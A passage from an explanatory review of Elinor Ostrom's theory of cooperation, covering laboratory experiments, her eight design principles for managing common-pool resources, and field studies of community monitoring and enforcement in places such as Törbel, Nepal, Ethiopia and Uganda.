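Ostrom answered by citing experiments that measured them separately. In one, 136 people played a prisoner's dilemma once and ranked the possible outcomes before learning what their partner had done. An egoist would most prefer to defect while the partner cooperated, but 40 per cent ranked mutual cooperation higher and 27 per cent were indifferent between the two. These people had already made their own choices, so some may have adjusted their rankings to justify those choices. In a survey of 181 students who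 made no such choice, the figures were lower but still substantial, at 27 and 25 per cent.

The preferences also changed with experience. After 72 people had played 12 rounds with changing partners, many of whom defected, only 19 per cent ranked mutual cooperation higher and 17 per cent were indifferent. This fits Ostrom's view that people revise their norms after bad experiences. But the idea that preferences change also gives researchers a new way to explain away awkward results, unless they first predict how much preferences will change.

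An experiment by Michael Cain provides stronger evidence because it measured generosity before the choice it was meant to predict. Participants first divided money with someone who had to accept whatever they offered. Cain called those who gave away at least 30 per cent "nice" and those who kept at least 70 per cent "stingy". The participants then played a prisoner's dilemma, knowing their partner's type. Nice players cooperated 69 per cent of the time with other nice players, but only 39 per cent with stingy ones. Egoists would have defected against both types, and unconditional altruists would have had no reason to treat them so differently.

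Unlike the egoist model, the theory also allows that rewards or penalties can reduce cooperation by displacing people's own reasons for cooperating. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had some groups play a prisoner's dilemma under an outside scheme that encouraged cooperation, while others played the ordinary game. The scheme raised cooperation at first. When all the groups then played the ordinary game, the groups that had never had the scheme cooperated more, especially if they had talked face to face.

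In a Swiss survey by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 50.8 per cent of respondents said they would accept a nuclear waste site in their community. When the researchers asked the same people to suppose that parliament would pay every resident substantial compensation, only 24.6 per cent said yes. An egoist who would accept the site for nothing should be more willing to accept it with compensation. However, the survey measured what people said they would accept, not what they would do in a binding vote.

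Ostrom also cited a meta-analysis of 128 laboratory studies, which found that tangible rewards tended to weaken people's interest in doing a task for its own sake. Frey and a colleague suggested that incentives weaken people's own motivation when people see them as controlling and strengthen it when people see them as supportive. To test this, researchers would have to establish how people see an incentive before observing its effect, because otherwise the theory could explain either result.

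### The rival explanation from repeated games

Many of the facts Ostrom wanted to explain also fit selfish behaviour in repeated games. Even selfish neighbours who share a canal for decades have good reason to cooperate and protect their reputations. On this view, trust is only an accurate estimate of what others will find profitable to do.

In her 2009 paper, Ostrom wrote that people may reciprocate because they calculate that it benefits them or because they believe it is right. Her best evidence that calculation is not enough comes from situations in which people do not expect to interact again. They contribute in games they play only once and, in the final round of repeated games, keep promises and sometimes pay to punish free riders, as she reported of punishment in 2000. Defenders of the selfish explanation can reply that people bring habits from everyday life, where they usually do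 meet again, but a habit that continues when it no longer benefits the person is a heuristic of the kind Ostrom described.

She also objected that repeated-game theory allows too many equilibria to predict which one a group will reach. Her own theory has a milder form of the same problem, because an assurance game has two equilibria. She could reply that trust determines which one occurs, and that researchers can measure trust by asking people what they expect, but a game theorist could use those expectations too. In 2005 Luis Fernando Medina proposed a rational-choice method of getting predictions from games with several equilibria, based on the range of beliefs that would lead players to each one.

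The two explanations therefore differ most clearly over what happens when the future matters less. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas that Dal Bó and Fréchette analysed, experienced players cooperated far more when another round was likely. Self-interest explains a good deal of cooperation between people who keep meeting. It is much worse at explaining penalties that can't bring any later benefit, or how conditional cooperators respond to others in games played only once.

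### Too many variables

Ostrom's 2009 paper discusses eight features of a situation that may affect cooperation, including group size, differences between members, communication and exit. It also cites Arun Agrawal's list of more than 30 features that scholars have linked to the management of common-pool resources. If each feature had only two possible values, eight would give 256 combinations and 30 would give more than a billion. Because few communities differ in only one respect and there are so many possible causes, almost any success or failure could be explained afterwards.

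An effect can also reverse. Face-to-face talk usually helps cooperation, but Ostrom thought it could make conflict worse in a small group whose members stood to gain very different amounts. She called the full set of connections among variables a "spaghetti plate" and said that no single study could analyse it.

Her solution was to test narrower claims about particular combinations. She predicted that a small group of similar people who meet face to face to discuss a public good will reach agreement easily and mostly keep their promises. She also predicted that members of a large, varied group will tend to overuse a common-pool resource if they can't talk and know nothing about each other's past behaviour. These predictions make the theory testable, but they describe extreme cases, and the egoist model also predicts overuse in the second. The theory is less specific about the many groups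 in between, such as a large group whose members can talk or a small one with sharply different interests.

Ostrom thought that experiments were especially useful here, because researchers can change one or two features and hold the rest constant. Alsobay and colleagues later went further, with a model that partly predicted how well groups would do under new combinations of rules. Their model supports her view that the combination of features matters, but they linked the rules of the game directly to the results, without measuring whether the rules affected the results through trust or reputation.

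To test that part of her theory, an experiment would need to change something such as the information people have about each other, measure whether they trust each other more, and check whether that explains any rise in cooperation. Ostrom wrote in 2000 that "no full-blown theory of collective action yet exists", and in 2009 she described her diagram of the connections as a general framework from which researchers could develop specific hypotheses.

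## Evidence from communities that manage shared resources

Ostrom based her theory on field research as well as experiments. In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who is in the group, what the rules are and when the game ends. Fishers, herders and irrigators often have to settle these questions themselves, and may live with the results for decades. Each would like the others to limit their use of the resource, and would like somebody else to make and enforce the rules. Field studies can show whether people solve both problems, and for how long. They are weaker evidence about causes than experiments, because communities differ in many ways at once.

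### A Swiss village and two forests in Nepal

Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) compares communities that managed shared resources for a very long time with others that failed. The anthropologist Robert Netting studied one of the successes, Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Families owned their fields and hay meadows privately but shared the forests and the high summer pastures. In 1483 the villagers set up an association to regulate the shared land. Outsiders who bought property in the village gained no right to the pastures.

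A rule from 1517 allowed each family to send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Cheating was hard to hide, because the villagers counted the cows at the start of the season to work out each family's share of the cheese. A local official fined anyone who sent too many and kept half the fine, so even a selfish official had a reason to enforce the rule. The cattle owners discussed the rules and elected officials at an annual meeting, and all citizens could vote on the village's statutes.

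The villagers had an equally simple method for timber. A forester marked the trees, and households cut them on a set date, divided the wood into equal stacks and assigned the stacks by lottery. Anyone who cut a tree on another day was obviously breaking the rules.

Similar arrangements failed in Dhulikhel, a forest in Nepal. *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) describes a study that compared it with Jylachitti, another Nepalese forest. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them with contributions from every household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards, and the users did not supervise them. The municipality had also banned all harvesting, even of the fallen twigs and leaf litter that villagers had always collected for firewood and animal bedding. Most villagers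 ignored the ban, and by the end of the study people were taking too much from the forest. The comparison can't separate the effect of the unsupervised guards from that of the unpopular ban.

### Eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues looked for specific rules that the long-lived communities had in common, but found only more general similarities. She listed eight, which she called design principles. Each helps with a different part of the free-rider problem:

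1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it begins and ends. Otherwise outsiders can take whatever the members save by holding back.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who benefit more also contribute more. People who do most of the work for little benefit eventually stop following the rules.
3. Most of the people affected by the rules can help to change them. They are then more likely to think the rules fair, and less likely to look for ways around them.
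4. Monitors check the resource and its users, and are either users themselves or answerable to them. Conditional cooperators can then keep cooperating without worrying that others are taking advantage of them.
5. Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences. One mistake doesn't drive anyone out of the group, but persistent free-riding becomes expensive.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. Without this, people may mistake an honest disagreement about a rule for cheating, and stop cooperating themselves.
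7. The government accepts the users' right to make their own rules. If it doesn't, anyone who dislikes a rule can ask outside officials to overturn it.
8. Where the resource is large, small groups belong to larger organisations. A village can't stop people upstream from taking its water unless both answer to some wider body.

Communities apply these principles in many ways. Ostrom reported in 2000 that some irrigation systems divide water by shares, some by the order in which farmers take it and some by land area. In a Peruvian system that Cox and his colleagues describe, farmers water one section of land at a time before moving on to the next. This saves water and lets everyone see who is irrigating, so monitoring takes almost no effort.

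### Testing the principles

Cox and his colleagues reviewed 91 studies published after Ostrom's book. They took 77 cases from these studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully and which principles it followed. They split three of the principles into two parts each. The table leaves out cases where the studies gave too little information.

| Feature | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
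|---|---|---|
| Clear membership | 31 of 33 (94%) | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 (85%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 20 (100%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 (77%) | 7 of 23 (30%) |
| Active monitors | 32 of 35 (91%) | 10 of 28 (36%) |
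| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 (93%) | 1 of 9 (11%) |
| Penalties that start small and increase | 13 of 17 (76%) | 7 of 19 (37%) |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | 26 of 28 (93%) | 8 of 14 (57%) |
| Government accepts users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 (87%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

Every feature was more common in the successful cases. The gap was widest for monitors who were accountable to the users and for benefits in proportion to contributions, though both comparisons included few failed cases. It was narrowest for government recognition and layers of organisation, and the gap for layers was not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.065).

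These figures probably overstate how much the principles help. The reviewers relied on each study's own account of a community's rules and results, and someone who finds a ruined forest may look harder for missing rules. The condition of a resource can also affect which rules a community adopts. In 95 community forests in India, Arun Agrawal and Ashwini Chhatre found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forest was already degraded.

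Some critics think Ostrom's principle about boundaries is too rigid. Herding groups in the Sahel, for instance, share overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it. Few of these critics want open access, so they agree with Ostrom that a group needs boundaries but disagree about how fixed those should be.

A more basic objection is that communities choose their own institutions. Those that set up monitoring may already have been more cooperative, and researchers are more likely to study long-lived communities than ones that collapsed early. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, Slough, Rubenson and colleagues (2021) addressed this by randomly choosing which communities received help to start monitoring. Their trials covered forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and polluted surface water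 in China. In all, 400 communities received the programme and 347 did not.

In most places, local organisations ran workshops, then trained and paid residents to check the resource and report what they found to their neighbours. In a policy brief on the trials, Purohit reports that in five of the six countries at least 80 per cent of communities carried out monitoring in every quarter of the year. Far fewer did so in Brazil, where the equipment did not work everywhere and the partner organisations were less present locally.

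Monitoring modestly reduced use or degradation of the resources, with the largest effects where the problem was worst. It also increased people's satisfaction with the resource and their knowledge of it. This is good evidence that monitoring helps even communities that did not choose it. But the programme lasted only 12 to 15 months and paid its monitors, so it is unclear whether they would have continued unpaid. It also tested only one of the eight principles.

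A trial in Namibia tested a broader programme, in which organisers spent four years helping communities manage their cattle and shared grazing land together. *Cooperation in the Commons* reports that eight of 13 measures of social and behavioural outcomes improved substantially, but the condition of the land, the productivity of the cattle and household finances did not improve, and some got worse. One possible reason is that the communities couldn't keep out herds from outside the programme. If so, the result supports Ostrom's first principle, because members achieve little by limiting their own grazing if outside herds eat the grass they save.

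### Cooperators and enforcement in Ethiopian forests

Penalties can deter rational egoists too, so a community that follows Ostrom's principles might not need conditional cooperators. Suppose a stolen tree is worth $10 and a thief has a one in four chance of getting caught. A first fine of $4 costs the thief $1 on average, so an egoist steals the tree. A $60 fine for repeat offenders raises the average cost to $15, so an egoist who faces it stops stealing. Ostrom pointed out that first penalties are often too small to make cheating unprofitable, and thought they worked by showing everyone that people notice offences. Even so, an egoist might obey for fear of the later penalties.

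However, someone still has to catch people who break the rules. Rustagi and colleagues (2010), in *Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, studied who does this work in 49 Ethiopian groups that manage forests. They asked 679 members how they would respond to each possible contribution in a two-person game, and used the answers to identify conditional cooperators. They also asked how much time people spent patrolling, and measured the condition of the forest by the number of young trees per hectare. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests and spent more time patrolling, even though patrolling brings little private benefit to the person who does it.

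Rustagi's later paper, *The interdependence of rules and cooperative values in commons management*, found that forests did best where groups had both formal rules on use and values that favoured cooperation, not just one of the two. A likely explanation is that rules do little when few members are willing to enforce them, since rules that worked simply by deterring egoists should also have helped groups with few cooperators. Once enforced, rules may still work partly by deterring egoists.

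### Elected monitors in Uganda

Communities that appoint an official to impose penalties must decide how to choose that person. Grossman and Baldassarri (2012), in *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation*, studied this choice with about 1,540 members of 50 Ugandan farmer associations. Each association sells its members' crops in bulk to get a better price. Members can sell to a local middleman instead, which leaves the association less to bargain with.

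*Essays on Leadership Selection and Public Goods Provision in Self-Help Organizations* (Grossman 2011) describes the experiment in detail. Groups of about ten farmers played six rounds of a linear public goods game. Each farmer received ten coins per round, worth about half a day's wage. The researchers doubled the contributions and divided them equally, so with ten players m was 0.2. A third of the groups played without penalties. The others played two rounds and then got a monitor, whom they either elected by secret ballot or chose by lot.

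The monitor no longer contributed to the common account and received nothing from it. After each round, the monitor could pay one coin to take three from a player who had given too little. Everyone saw which contributions the monitor penalised, but not who had made them.

Over the last four rounds, groups with a monitor chosen by lot gave 15 per cent more than groups without one, and groups with an elected monitor gave 25 per cent more. Contributions rose as soon as the monitors took office, before they had penalised anyone. After a penalty, players gave about 0.6 coins more in the next round under a monitor chosen by lot, and almost one coin more under an elected monitor.

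Grossman attributes the difference to legitimacy: people feel more obliged to obey a monitor they chose. Elected monitors did not penalise more people, and before taking office they had contributed slightly less than the monitors chosen by lot. But there is some evidence that they set a higher standard. When Grossman compared monitors who faced similar contributions in the first round that allowed penalties, the lowest contribution that went unpunished averaged 4.0 coins under elected monitors and 2.9 under those chosen by lot. Stricter enforcement could therefore explain part of the difference in later rounds.

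The results also matched some of what farmers did outside the game. In groups with elected monitors, farmers who had sold crops through their association gave more in the game than those who had sold only to middlemen, but the link was not clear in the other groups. Members who knew how their association's manager was chosen were about 12 percentage points more likely to have sold coffee through it, although people who use an association regularly would know more about how it works.

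Electing leaders doesn't always help communities cooperate. *Elections and Collective Action* reports that electing clan chiefs in Liberia reduced contributions to collective projects, increased participation in protests and riots, and did not significantly improve most kinds of collective action. A chief has many other duties and may have political opponents, unlike the monitor in a short game.

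How enforcers are paid may also matter. The review *Punishment* describes another Liberian experiment in which penalties from leaders promoted cooperation only when the leaders received a flat fee instead of profiting from the penalties. Törbel's official kept half of each fine, but anyone could count the cows, so fining someone unfairly would have been hard.

### When outside rules displace cooperation

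Ostrom thought that outside rules might displace people's own willingness to cooperate, and that weakly enforced rules might be the worst. Without outside rules, people may develop their own norms, and under strict enforcement they will obey even if they have none. Weak enforcement discourages people from developing norms but still leaves cheating worthwhile.

In one of the experiments behind this claim, Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis (2000) had groups of eight villagers in three Colombian villages decide how much time to spend collecting firewood from a forest. Collecting more earned each person more, but eroded the soil and made everyone's water worse. After several rounds, some groups could discuss what to do, while others faced a limit with a fine for exceeding it. Each person had only a one in 16 chance of being inspected in any round, so a selfish person would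 treat a $16 fine as a $1 charge. Even so, if everyone was selfish, the fine should have reduced collecting slightly.

The groups that could talk cooperated more than those with the fine, but this may only mean that talk works better than a weak fine. Better evidence of displacement is that people under the fine cut back at first, but then made choices closer to an egoist's than they had before the rule existed. Some of this change may be the decline in cooperation that usually comes with repetition.

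Evidence from real irrigation systems supports the same conclusion. Ostrom cites a study by Pranab Bardhan of 48 systems in India. In every village where a government agency allocated the water, farmers often broke the rules, and they tended to give less to the village fund. Farmers who thought most farmers had helped write the rules had a better opinion of both the rules and their neighbours' compliance. This evidence is harder to interpret, however, because governments may take over systems that were already in difficulty.

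*Understanding sustainable cooperation* goes further, arguing that formal monitoring and penalties generally reduce people's motivation to cooperate, so that cooperation breaks down once monitoring weakens. The trials in six countries count against so broad a claim, since outsiders introduced monitoring and the resources benefited. The monitors in these trials were residents who mainly provided information, whereas the Colombian villagers faced a limit they had not chosen. Even so, people became less willing to help protect the resource in Peru, although they became more willing in Liberia. The effect of outside help probably depends on what it replaces.

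### Other goods and larger groups

Success with a common-pool resource does not mean that the same people would contribute to a public good. Each extra herd in Törbel would have left less grass for the others, so the villagers had a strong reason to limit membership. The principle of limiting membership has no direct equivalent for public goods. But rules and patrols are themselves public goods for the people who share a resource, so communities that maintain them for generations have solved at least one public goods problem.

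Size is a bigger difficulty, because most of the evidence comes from villages, where people can watch each other and expect to go on meeting. Even there, rapid migration can destroy cooperation, because newcomers may not trust the residents or know their norms. For larger populations, Ostrom proposed building up from small groups. Some farmer-run irrigation systems have five layers of organisation, each with its own rules, but layering had the weakest support of Ostrom's design principles in the review by Cox and his colleagues.

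Ostrom also studied large systems directly, as she recounted in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009). In California, cities, companies and other users were pumping so much water from a coastal basin that seawater was seeping in. They met in a private association, went to court and eventually asked the legislature and voters for a special district to refill the basin. In the 1970s she and her colleagues studied policing in 80 American metropolitan areas. They found that areas with many separate departments were no less efficient than areas with few, and that departments rarely duplicated each other's work. Small departments did well at direct services such as patrols, but a few large providers could run radio communications and crime laboratories more efficiently.

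These cases support Ostrom's view that small units can work within a larger system. They don't show that large populations can do without compulsion, since taxes pay for the police and the water users relied on courts and legislation. Ostrom also counted the global atmosphere as a common-pool resource. No country can be shut out of it, and no government has authority over all countries to settle their disputes.
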